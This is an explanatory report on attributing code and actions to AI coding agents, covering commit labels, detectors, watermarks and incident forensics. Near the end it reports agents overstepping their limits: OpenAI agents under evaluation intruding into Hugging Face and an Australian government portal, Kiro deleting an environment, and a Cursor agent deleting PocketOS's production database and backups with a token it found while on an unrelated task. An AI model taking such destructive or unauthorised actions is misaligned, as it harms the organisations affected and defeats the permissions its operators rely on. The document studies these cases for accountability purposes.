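In the October 2025 version of the collection, a search for Claude Code's bot account found 28,154 commits. Adding its standard commit text raised the total to 850,157, so the account alone had found 3.3% of them. GitHub Copilot had left configuration files in 92,276 projects in an earlier version but appeared in fewer than 0.5% of commits. Khosravani and Mockus also compared their commit counts with AIDev, a collection of *pull requests*, which are proposals to merge changes into a project:

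| Agent | Pull requests in AIDev | Labelled commits in the census |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 814,522 | 843 |
| Claude Code | 5,137 | 850,157 |

Claude Code's use shows up mainly in commits and Codex's mainly in pull requests, so counting only one kind of record would make one of the tools look almost unused. Khosravani and Mockus attribute this to how developers use the tools. Claude Code's users tend to commit directly, while Codex's work often arrives in pull requests that projects squash when they merge them, which erases the agent's name from the commit history.

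Even the combined total is a lower bound, because an agent that works under a developer's name may leave no trace, and people can delete trailers or paste code from a chatbot. Human code is mistaken for AI code less often, since few people have a reason to put an AI label on code they wrote themselves. Still, in the hand checks, matches on author names were right only 79% to 87% of the time, while matches on bot accounts were always right.

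The share of commits tagged as AI-assisted is a lower bound, and the true share may be much higher. In Linux 7.3, 10% of commits had tags. If contributors tagged half of their AI-assisted commits, the true share would be 20%, and if they tagged a quarter, it would be 40%. The tagged share of kernel commits roughly doubled between July and October 2026, but more AI use, better compliance or both could explain the increase. As with log entries, a reader should treat the origin of an unlabelled commit as unknown.

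Labelled commits may also contain different kinds of work from the rest. Devin, a coding agent that leaves traces in both pull requests and commits, added features in 45% of its classified pull requests but 21% of its commits, and fixed bugs in 27% of those pull requests but 46% of its commits. This affects research on the quality of AI-written code. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues studied about 302,600 labelled commits and found that 22.7% of the problems they introduced were still present in the latest version of the code. That result covers only AI use that developers or their tools disclosed, and undisclosed work could be better or worse.

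## Identifying agent-written work that carries no label

When a commit has no label, an investigator can look for signs of an agent in the work. Researchers have trained detectors that use the wording, size and code of a change, and AI companies have begun to embed statistical watermarks in their models' output. Both methods give only a probability, and neither identifies the principal.

### Which agent, or whether an agent at all

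A detector can try to tell which of several known agents made a change, or whether an agent or a person made it. Scores on the first task are much higher, and readers can easily mistake them for scores on the second.

Ghaleb tried the first task in *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (January 2026), using 33,580 pull requests from the AIDev collection. The pull requests were made by OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. Ghaleb described each one with 41 features, such as the length of its commit messages and the density of comments in its code. Two standard classifiers, XGBoost and a random forest, reached F1 scores of 97.2% and 94.9%, respectively.

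F1 combines two measures. *Precision* is the share of a detector's flags that are right, and *recall* is the share of the real cases that it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

When the classifier labeled a pull request as Claude Code's, it was right 82% of the time, but it found only 57% of Claude Code's pull requests, for an F1 of 67%. The overall F1 is much higher because it weights each agent by its number of pull requests, and Codex made 65% of them. The unweighted average across the five agents is about 89%. A classifier that always predicted Codex would have a weighted F1 of about 51%.

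The classifier's training data contained no human work, and it can only output the name of one of the five agents, so it would attribute a pull request written by a person to an agent.

Traits that distinguish agents from each other may not help distinguish them from people. *AgenTag*, a second study by Ghaleb (August 2026), found that Copilot begins 97% of its pull requests with a commit called "Initial plan", which few people would write. Codex's commit messages are unusually short for an agent, with a median of 35 characters. This distinguishes Codex from Devin but makes it look more like a person, because people write short messages too.

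Some of the January result probably came from labels as well. Its most important feature was the share of commit messages with more than one line. In August, Ghaleb found that removing trailers and other self-identification reduced that share from 55% to 2% for Copilot.

### Telling agents from people

For *AgenTag*, Ghaleb added 6,618 pull requests that AIDev lists as human, and removed trailers, links to tools and the tools' names before training. The system converts each pull request into a list of numbers and learns to place work by the same author close together. It then compares a new pull request with the average for each known author. On samples with equal numbers of agent and human pull requests, where guessing would score about 0.5, the results were:

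| Evidence | F1 |
|---|---|
| Title and description of the pull request | 0.85 |
| The same, plus commit messages | 0.88 |
| All signals | 0.89 |
| Code alone | 0.65 |

The human pull requests came from more popular projects, so the detector might have learned to recognise projects instead of authors. Ghaleb checked this by using only projects with both human and agent pull requests and testing on projects the detector had not seen. The score from titles and descriptions fell to 0.81, so most of the signal remained.

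Of the 6,618 pull requests labeled "human", 334 (5%) disclosed an agent's help in their text, so they were mislabeled. The detector had never seen these disclosures, yet they appeared in 39% of the "human" pull requests that it rated at least 90% likely to be an agent's. This is good evidence that it had learned real signs of agent work, and it means that some of its apparent mistakes were correct.

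In October, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) studied single commits rather than pull requests in *Agent or Human?*, which matters because many commits never pass through a pull request. They collected 7,837,946 commits from 1,226 projects and identified agents' commits by bot accounts and Claude Code's commit trailer. They then hid these signatures and tested detectors on projects absent from the training data. They covered the same agents as Ghaleb, except that Google Jules replaced Codex, whose commits their rules could not identify.

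The best detector on the full test set was based on which words appeared in the commit message and code. Its AUC (area under the curve) was 0.859, meaning it would score a randomly chosen agent commit above a randomly chosen human one about 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But its precision was only 0.332, so about two out of three commits it flagged were labelled human.

### Why most flags can be wrong

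A detector can rank commits well and still produce mostly false alarms if agents made few of the commits. Suppose a detector has 90% sensitivity, which is another name for recall, and 90% specificity, meaning that it correctly leaves 90% of human commits unflagged. A company runs it on 1,000 commits:

| | Agents made 300 | Agents made 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent commits flagged | 270 | 45 |
| Human commits flagged | 70 | 95 |
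| Share of flags that are right | 79% | 32% |

The detector is equally good in both columns, but the second has more human commits to flag by mistake and fewer agent commits to find.

Agents made 5.9% of the commits in Horikawa and colleagues' test. Per 1,000 commits, the best detector flagged about 88, including 29 of the 59 made by agents. A detector's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, depends partly on how common agent commits are. Horikawa and colleagues also trained a detector on data from June 2025 and never updated it. As Claude Code's share of the test commits grew from 0.3% to 10.8%, the precision of this detector's Claude Code flags rose from 2.8% to 32%, though its ranking of commits did not clearly improve.

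This is why scores from balanced samples can mislead. If *AgenTag*, which scored 0.89, made mistakes equally often in both directions, about 30% of its flags would be right in a company where agents made 5% of the pull requests. A weighted F1 can also mislead, in a different way. The best detector on commits had a weighted F1 of 0.919, but labelling every commit "human" would have scored 0.912.

### What the detectors rely on

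Most of the signal for telling agent commits from human ones comes from the length of the message and the size of the change. In a typical project, the median Claude Code commit message has 73 words, compared with 10 for the median human one. Horikawa and colleagues built a baseline that uses only the number of words in the message, lines changed and files changed. Its AUC was 0.789, almost the same as the 0.792 of an XGBoost detector with 32 features.

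In a comparison of agent and human commits of similar size from the same project, language and month, the XGBoost detector's AUC for Claude Code fell from 0.786 to 0.543, not much better than guessing. An engineer can therefore remove most of the evidence by telling the agent to keep its commit messages short or by writing them personally. The difference could also disappear because people's commit messages have been growing longer.

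Using a more capable model did not clearly improve detection. On a sample of 4,000 commits, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, given 16 examples, reached an AUC of 0.802, compared with 0.783 for XGBoost. The difference was within the margin of error.

Detectors also do worse on agents that were not in their training data. When Horikawa and colleagues left Claude Code out of the training data, XGBoost's AUC for it was 0.702 and the word-based detector's was 0.524. With a threshold chosen on the other agents, XGBoost found only 0.5% of Claude Code's commits. In a separate test, Ghaleb measured how well *AgenTag* could recognise that a pull request came from none of the agents it was trained on, and it reached an AUC of 0.837. This could help a company notice a new tool, but it is another test that included no human work.

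Even familiar agents change over time. The detector from June 2025 had an AUC of 0.83 for Copilot in July 2025, 0.61 in May 2026 and 0.78 in August 2026. During part of that period, the "Initial plan" line appeared in fewer of Copilot's commits, then became more common again. A company that used the detector to count Copilot's commits might have reported a fall and a recovery that never happened.

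Agent-written code is even harder to identify when it comes without a message. For *AICD Bench*, Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026) assembled two million code samples written by people and by 77 AI models. They trained detectors on solutions to algorithm problems in Python, Java and C++, then tested them on other languages and other kinds of software as well. The average F1 was 0.63 on familiar material and about 0.20 on unfamiliar kinds of software. Over the whole test, the best detector they trained scored 0.43, below the 0.46 for random guessing. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an AI model prompted to reason step by step, scored 0.62. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) tried seven detectors made for prose and found that they performed poorly on code.

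The detectors tested in *AICD Bench* all mistook some of the same human samples for AI, but there was no AI sample that they all misclassified as human. Orel and colleagues found nothing machine-like in those human samples, which differed only from the human code in the training data. A programmer with an unusual style could therefore face repeated false accusations, and running a second detector wouldn't help.

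### How a statistical watermark works

The AI company adds a watermark while the model writes, so the watermark doesn't depend on the agent's habits. A language model produces text one token at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, then normally uses a random number to choose one. For example, after "The weather today was cold and", "overcast" and "grey" might both be likely.

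A watermark makes these choices depend on a secret key. In one common design, the software uses the key and the preceding text to split the vocabulary into two groups of tokens, then makes one group more likely to be chosen. The split changes at every step, so no word becomes common enough for a reader to notice. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which Anthropic has adapted for Claude, uses the key and the last few words in place of the random number. According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), this changes only the source of the randomness, so Claude doesn't choose words it would otherwise avoid.

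Someone with the key can test a passage by working out which tokens the key favoured at each step and counting the matches. Every's *Claude’s Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) illustrates this with a 55-word paragraph that has eight places where another word would have worked as well. Seven of the eight choices match the key in the watermarked version, compared with four in the unmarked version.

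If each choice in unmarked text has an even chance of matching the pattern, the chance of seven or more matches out of eight is about 3.5%. In a passage ten times as long, the chance of 70 or more matches out of 80 is less than one in 500 billion. Real detectors use more elaborate scores, but they also need enough free choices to distinguish the pattern from chance.

*OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports figures OpenAI has published for its own watermarking system. The system detects about 80% of marked 200-token passages (roughly 150 words) when the target is to flag 1% of unmarked ones by mistake. Changing a quarter of the words reduces detection to 17%.

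The low rate of false alarms helps when marked text is rare. If 50 of 1,000 passages carried the mark, the test would correctly flag 40 of them and wrongly flag about 10 others, so about 81% of its flags would be right. If someone had changed a quarter of the words in each of the 50 marked passages, the test would correctly flag only eight or nine, and fewer than half of its flags would be right.

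### Why code carries less of the mark

A watermark can affect a model's output only where more than one next token would fit. Only one fits after "2 + 2 =", and much of a program is similarly constrained because a different symbol would break it. Short scripts are even harder to watermark because they contain few tokens.

*Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (2026) explains the limit with a simplified model that chooses between two tokens. If one token has a 90% chance and the other 10%, the choice is equivalent to flipping a fair coin one time in five and taking the likelier token the other four times. The watermark can replace only the coin flips, so it can use about 20 of every 100 such choices.

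*SSG* (2026) analyses another weakness of watermarking code by favouring certain tokens. If only two tokens are plausible, a random division of the vocabulary will put both on the same side about half the time, and favouring that side then doesn't affect the choice between them. Favouring tokens more strongly can damage the program. *Preserving Structure, Strengthening Signals* (2026) gives the example of a watermark that favours a full stop where the programming language's grammar doesn't allow one, and proposes filtering out such tokens first.

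Comments leave more room for a watermark than the code itself, since their wording doesn't affect what the program does. Anthropic says Claude's watermark can appear in comments and expects it to have a negligible effect on the code itself. But comments are also the easiest part of a program to delete. In *CODE ACROSTIC*, Lin, Xin and colleagues (2025) found that removing comments greatly weakened existing code watermarks, and they designed a watermark that looks for the less constrained parts of a program.

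A clean-up script like `cleanup.sh` would be a poor candidate for a watermark test. Most of its 40 lines would have to use the cloud provider's exact commands, and `prod-invoices` would have to match the company's spelling. The author could choose only the variable names, the comments and perhaps the order of a few steps.

### Whose watermark it is

Each AI company has its own key and may use a different method, so a test for Claude's mark can't detect text from OpenAI's or Google's models. An investigator who doesn't know which model wrote a script would have to try every company's detector. Claude's detector is in private preview, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Regulators, journalists, researchers and some companies that must check their own output can apply to use it, but an ordinary company investigating a vendor's script might not qualify.

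Many outputs carry no mark. Anthropic marks text from its supported models worldwide, including in Claude Code, but warns that some older models may not carry the mark reliably if a developer changes certain settings. OpenAI's approach is narrower. According to Rijo, it planned to mark ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU, while developers who build their own products on its models have to opt in. Bonk (2026) confirms in *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code* that the EU marks cover code. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, OpenAI calls watermarking an early technology with significant limitations.

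A company that runs a model on its own computers decides whether to add a watermark. Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* explains how to add one and how to train a detector for one configuration. An outsider needs the watermarking key and that configuration to test for the watermark.

Claude's watermark contains nothing about the user, the organisation or the conversation. If the vendor's agent and the company's coding agent both ran on Claude, even a clearly detected watermark in `cleanup.sh` would not show which of them wrote it.

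### Work with more than one author

Much real code has no single correct label of "human" or "agent", although the discussion so far has assumed one. An engineer may write a function, ask an agent to extend it, correct the result and then have the agent tidy the whole file. Horikawa and colleagues cite a study in which 45% of Claude Code's merged pull requests had undergone further changes. Squashing can then combine the human's and the agent's work into one commit.

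Detectors often misclassify work that a person and an AI model both contributed to. Orel and colleagues tested detectors on code that a person had written and an AI model had then rewritten or completed. Their best detector classified 58% of it as fully AI-generated and only 39% as mixed. Anthropic's watermark test also can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited.

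Counting lines doesn't settle who wrote a script either. Suppose the vendor's agent wrote a version of `cleanup.sh` that deleted buckets nobody had opened for 365 days, and the engineer changed the number to 30. The agent would have written 39 of the 40 lines, but the engineer's line could be why `prod-invoices` was deleted. Since "who wrote the script?" has no useful single answer, an investigator should ask who wrote the first version, who changed the lines that mattered and who decided to run the result.

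People may also disagree about what counts as an agent's work. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines, with no agent signature in its commits. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, and more than 240 users endorsed the decision, but the contributor said that AI had only completed lines as they typed. The available evidence did not show which account was right. Even people who accepted the contributor's account could disagree about whether that much autocompletion made the code AI-generated.

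### What such evidence can support

A security team with time to review only a few unlabelled commits could reasonably start with the ones a detector scores highest. In Horikawa and colleagues' test, the top-scoring 1% of commits included five times as many agent commits as a random 1% would have. That was still only about 5% of all the agent commits, so the team should expect to miss most of the agents' work.

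A company can also use a detector to estimate how much of its code agents write, even when it can't trust individual flags. If it knows the detector's error rates, it can correct for them:

true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false alarm rate)

In the earlier example with 50 agent commits, the detector flagged 14% of the 1,000, so the estimate is (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 5%, which is correct. But if the false alarm rate on this company's code were 12%, the same 14% would mean a true share of only 2.6%. The company therefore has to measure the error rates on its own recent commits whose authors it knows, and measure them again as agents change. These commits may also differ from the undisclosed ones it wants to count.

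When a project requires disclosure, a high detector score on an unlabelled commit is a fair reason to ask the contributor how they made it, but not to reject the work or discipline anyone. If the human labels were accurate, two out of three people accused using the best commit detector would have done nothing wrong. The lack of a flag doesn't prove that a person made the commit either, since agents made about 3% of the commits this detector didn't flag, compared with 5.9% of all commits.

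A watermark in a long, unedited document is stronger evidence, but it is evidence only that a particular AI vendor's model helped produce the document. A company should keep work in its logs or repositories labeled "unknown" until it finds a record of who acted. It can store the detector's score beside the label as a lead.

If maintainers need to know which commits agents made, Horikawa and colleagues advise them to require a trailer and have software check for it before accepting a change. This check can confirm that the trailer is present but not that it is true. They also urge the makers of coding agents to put attribution in signed commit data that survives squashing, because the study's detectors could not recover it afterwards.

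## Reconstructing an incident and stating what the records prove

Suppose the company that lost its `prod-invoices` storage bucket had prepared for an investigation. Its coding agent, Codebot, used delegated tokens. Its gateway kept copies of what outside agents sent, and its rules required a person's approval before an agent deleted production storage. Codebot's maker ran the agent on its own servers and logged every session. An investigator now has to explain why the bucket is gone.

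The investigator should first save the records that will disappear soonest. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a process model for investigating AI systems, proposes an order of volatility for deciding what to collect first. In this case, the session log and the vendor's records probably come first, because other companies hold them and may delete them within weeks.

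The investigator collects eight records, listed here in the order of their timestamps:

| Time (UTC) | Kept by | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 14:01:12 | Codebot's maker | `a1`: the engineer asks session 417 to remove unused storage |
| 14:01:14 | Company's identity system | Token `tk-3306` lets session 417 list and delete buckets for the engineer until 14:15 |
| 14:05:20 | Company's gateway | `b1`, parent `a1`: session 417 sends the vendor's agent a list of buckets and receives `cleanup.sh`, hash `3fa1`, with the vendor's signature |
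| 14:06:00 | Company's code repository | Commit `b72e90` adds `cleanup.sh`, hash `3fa1`, with the engineer as author |
| 14:06:58 | Company's approval service | `ap-2291`: the engineer approves session 417's request to delete `logs-2023` |
| 14:07:31.340 | Cloud provider | A request with token `tk-3306` deletes `prod-invoices`; no parent identifier |
| 14:07:31.480 | Codebot's maker | `b2`, parent `a1`: session 417 runs `cleanup.sh`, hash `3fa1`, with token `tk-3306` |
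| 14:07:33 | Company's invoice service | The service cannot find `prod-invoices` |

### From the deletion back to the request

The reconstruction starts with the cloud provider's log entry, because the provider carried out the deletion. The invoice service's error two seconds later confirms that the bucket was gone.

The provider's entry names the engineer as the principal and session 417 as the actor, but the storage service copied both names from the token, so the entry does not independently confirm them. Independent confirmation comes from the session log, where Codebot's maker separately recorded that session 417 used the same token. The token also worked only with a key that stayed on the maker's servers, so a stolen copy of the token would have been useless.

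Next, the investigator looks for the step that caused the deletion and finds no parent identifier, because the vendor's script dropped the trace header. The investigator therefore checks the token instead. Session 417 used the token for only one command in that minute, `b2`, and line 31 of the script that `b2` ran deletes `prod-invoices`. The script almost certainly sent the deletion request, but this link is an inference because the agent could have sent the request separately. The parent identifier of `b2` leads to `a1`, the engineer's request.

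The timestamps seem to contradict this, since they place the deletion 140 ms before the agent started the script. But if each clock may be off by 150 ms, the investigator can't tell from the timestamps which event came first, so the script may still have caused the deletion. The investigator can use that cause to correct the provider's clock only if some other record establishes it. Otherwise, citing the corrected times as evidence that the script ran first would be circular.

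The investigator then checks what authority the agent had at 14:07:31. *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* (Goli, 2026) warns that a least-privilege policy does not prove an agent had least privilege when an incident happened. The evidence has to show the permissions in force at the time. The token was valid and allowed deletion, but company rules also required approval, and the only approval on record was for `logs-2023`. The investigator should check the version of the rules that applied on 12 November, because someone may have tightened them since.

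The script has the same hash in the gateway's log, the repository and the session log, so nobody changed the file on the way. The commit lists the engineer as its author, but the gateway received the same file from the vendor 40 seconds earlier. The author field shows only whose Git settings the agent used.

The company's records end at the vendor. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) explains that tracing an action further is difficult because the affected organisation can see the harmful actions but not the session behind them, while the vendor has detailed session logs but no efficient way to find the right session. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face investigated the attack while OpenAI separately investigated odd activity in its evaluation, and the attack was attributed only when the two investigations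 connected. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI linked its agents to it on 20 July, according to Goli. The company can help its own vendor find the session by sending the exact time of the exchange and the script's hash.

### Grading the findings

Some of these conclusions rest on much better evidence than others, and the investigator's report should make that clear. Four grades are enough:

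- *Shown*: records from at least two parties support the finding, and neither party copied it from the other.
- *Supported*: one party's record supports the finding, and nothing contradicts it.
- *Inferred*: no record states the finding, but it explains the records better than the alternatives do.
- *Unknown*: the records fit several answers, or no record covers the point.

The grades belong to individual findings because one action raises several questions. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) separates, for example, the policy basis of an agent's action from the source of its parameters. For the bucket, the five questions behind "who did it" receive these answers:

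| Question | Finding | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Who carried out the action? | Session 417 of the coding agent | Shown |
| | It did so by running `cleanup.sh` | Inferred |
| Who asked for it? | The engineer asked only for *unused* storage to go | Supported |
| Who authorised it? | The company's token allowed the deletion | Shown |
| | Nobody gave the approval that company rules required | Supported |
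| Who made the code? | The vendor released the script | Shown |
| | Who or what wrote it | Unknown |
| Who is answerable? | Depends on law, contracts and company policy | Unknown from these records |

The vendor could improve one of these grades by producing a log of who wrote the script. If the log recorded the vendor's own agent as the author, that finding would become "supported". If it recorded a contractor and the contractor's records matched, the finding would become "shown".

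*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter scale for cases in which agents or their operators may tamper with the evidence. A story pieced together from a trace counts only as a hypothesis. A sealed, complete log from one witness can support a description of what happened. To claim that an event caused the harm, investigators must also replay the incident without that event and see whether the harm still occurs. To name a principal, they also need independent witnesses in separate trust domains.

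*HANSARD* is a proposed design, not a working system, and Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge that replay may be impossible with a closed model that changes without notice. Few companies will replay an incident such as the deletion of a bucket. But the requirement for independent witnesses is worth applying before a company disciplines an employee, because a single party's log may be wrong or serve that party's interests.

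Companies may also ask AI models to read their logs, and models can be poor at reporting that a link is missing. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 64 cases from a simulated bank. The bank's agents could cite their sources with labels such as `in-3`, and a separate table linked each label to a record. Without the table, the evidence could not support a definite answer in 28 of the cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still made an unsupported claim in 26 of those 28, and 22 of the 26 claims were correct.

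Yun and colleagues count such answers as unsupported even when they are correct, and give credit for answering "insufficient evidence" when that is justified. With the table restored, the model gave a correct, supported answer in 24 of the 28 cases. A second model, GPT-5.6 Luna, gave 11 of the same correct but unsupported answers as Sonnet, so two models that agree may have made the same guess. An ordinary program that matched text and looked up labels handled all 64 cases correctly, with or without the table.

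A model that read the bucket records would probably conclude that `cleanup.sh` deleted the bucket, and it would probably be right, but the finding should still be labeled "inferred". An investigator can use a model to suggest links, then use a simple program to check that the identifiers match.

### The same incident with the engineer's credentials

Suppose the agent had used the engineer's own credentials. The identity system would have logged only the engineer's sign-in that morning, and the provider's entry would have named only the engineer. The approval service couldn't have distinguished the agent from the engineer, so it would not have recorded any request as the agent's.

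| Finding | Delegated token | Engineer's credentials | Engineer's credentials, session log lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coding agent sent the delete request | Shown | Inferred | Unknown |
| The engineer asked only for unused storage to go | Supported | Supported | Unknown |
| The deletion broke the approval rule for agents | Supported | Inferred | Unknown |
| The vendor released the script | Shown | Shown | Shown |

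If the session log survives, it shows the agent running a script that names the bucket at almost the same time as the deletion. This is good evidence that the agent sent the deletion request, but the engineer could have sent the same request with the same credentials. If the log is lost, the remaining records are consistent with the engineer getting a script from the vendor's agent, saving it and running it personally. South calls this kind of logging a "black hole for accountability and forensics". The approval rule covers only agents, so without the session log the investigator can't tell whether anyone broke it.

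Nian and colleagues point out that no analysis after an incident can recover a field that every record omitted and that left no trace elsewhere. Signing the log at that point doesn't help much either, because the signature can't show whether someone changed the log before it was signed.

### Testing attribution before an incident

A company can find these gaps before an incident by testing its records with actions whose actors it knows. Testers carry out the actions in a copy of the company's systems and list who or what performed each one. Investigators who haven't seen the list get only the logs. For each action, they name the actor or answer "unknown", then try to trace the action back to the original request. The test should include difficult cases, such as an agent using an engineer's credentials, a person typing in a terminal that an agent opened, and a script that drops the trace header.

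Suppose agents carry out 120 of the test actions and people carry out 80:

| Actual actor | Labelled "agent" | Labelled "human" | Labelled "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent (120) | 84 | 12 | 24 |
| Human (80) | 2 | 58 | 20 |

The investigators labelled 142 of the 200 actions correctly (71%) and 14 wrongly (7%), and left 44 as "unknown" (22%). They traced a complete chain back to a request for 66 of the 120 agent actions (55%). Their median time to answer was six minutes, but the slowest tenth of answers took more than two hours.

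These figures should stay separate, because guessing can raise a single accuracy score. If the company labelled all 44 unknowns "human", accuracy would rise from 71% to 81%, since 20 of those actions were human. But the number of agent actions labelled "human" would triple from 12 to 36, and almost a third of all "human" labels would be wrong.

The testers should also check why each "unknown" occurred. Suppose the necessary record was missing in 35 cases and the investigators overlooked it in the other nine. By the standard of Yun and colleagues, "unknown" is the correct answer in the 35 cases, and only better logging would reduce their number. For the other nine, the investigators need better search tools or training.

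Labeling an agent's action as human can lead a company to blame an employee for something they didn't do. It also leaves the agent running with the same permissions, so the agent may do it again. Labeling a human's action as an agent's can protect a person who caused the damage, perhaps deliberately. A dishonest employee could cause this error by typing commands in a terminal that an agent had opened. A company should therefore set a separate limit on the rate of each error, and the limit on false "human" labels should be very low if managers use the log in disciplinary cases.

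A small test can't prove that an error never happens. Even if none of the 120 agent actions had received a "human" label, the true rate of this error could still be as high as about 2.5%, by the common rule of thumb that divides three by the number of trials. The testers can learn more from the same actions by withholding one log at a time and seeing which findings drop a grade.

The time to answer should start at the action, not at the first alarm. Nian and colleagues measure a related delay, from a violation to the earliest moment it is visible in the records. Delays between organisations can be much longer. Goli reports that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal on 18 June 2026 and that the agency, Services Australia, received no notice until 10 September, 84 days later.

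The results also show what the company can promise about its records. Sardianos and colleagues recommend that, before its agents start work, an organisation sign and publish a statement of which channels it records and which it doesn't. After an incident, investigators can then tell evidence the company never collected from evidence that has gone missing.

### When the actor is known and the fault is not

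Even after a perfect score on this test, people could still dispute who was at fault. In December 2025, part of AWS was interrupted, and press reports linked the interruption to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools* covers both the newspaper's account and Amazon's. The newspaper's sources described a 13-hour interruption after engineers let Kiro make changes and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon blamed "user error" in the form of a misconfigured role, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool. Both accounts can be true, because Kiro may have chosen the deletion while using a role that someone had misconfigured.

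A dispute from April 2026 is better documented and closer to the case of the deleted bucket. The coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports the founder's account, in which a single call to the cloud provider Railway deleted the database and its backups.

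Railway agrees that an agent sent the call. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes for Railway that its system treated the request like any other command with a valid token. The agent had found the token in a file on the customer's machine. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the founder's own post, adds that the agent was working on an unrelated task and that nobody had asked it to delete anything. The two companies differ on what went wrong:

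| Issue | Crane, for PocketOS | Abdelwahab, for Railway |
|---|---|---|
| The token | PocketOS created it to manage web domains, and Railway gave no warning that it could delete data | It had account-wide access; narrower tokens existed, but the choice wasn't obvious |
| The deletion | Railway should have required confirmation | The system had always carried out valid requests at once; it now delays deletions by 48 hours |
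| The backups | Railway kept them in the same volume as the data, so they disappeared too | Railway also kept copies elsewhere, and has recovered the data |

Crane also blames Cursor, whose advertised safeguards didn't stop the agent. When asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only a test environment. Crane quotes this reply and calls it a confession. Sardianos and colleagues would treat it as something that itself needs explaining, because a model's stated reasons may not match what drove its behaviour. The reply, written after the deletion, is therefore weak evidence of why the agent acted.

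To settle this dispute, it would help to know exactly what Railway's website displayed when PocketOS created the token and what their contract promised about backups. More detailed logs of the deletion would add little, since both companies already agree on what the agent did.
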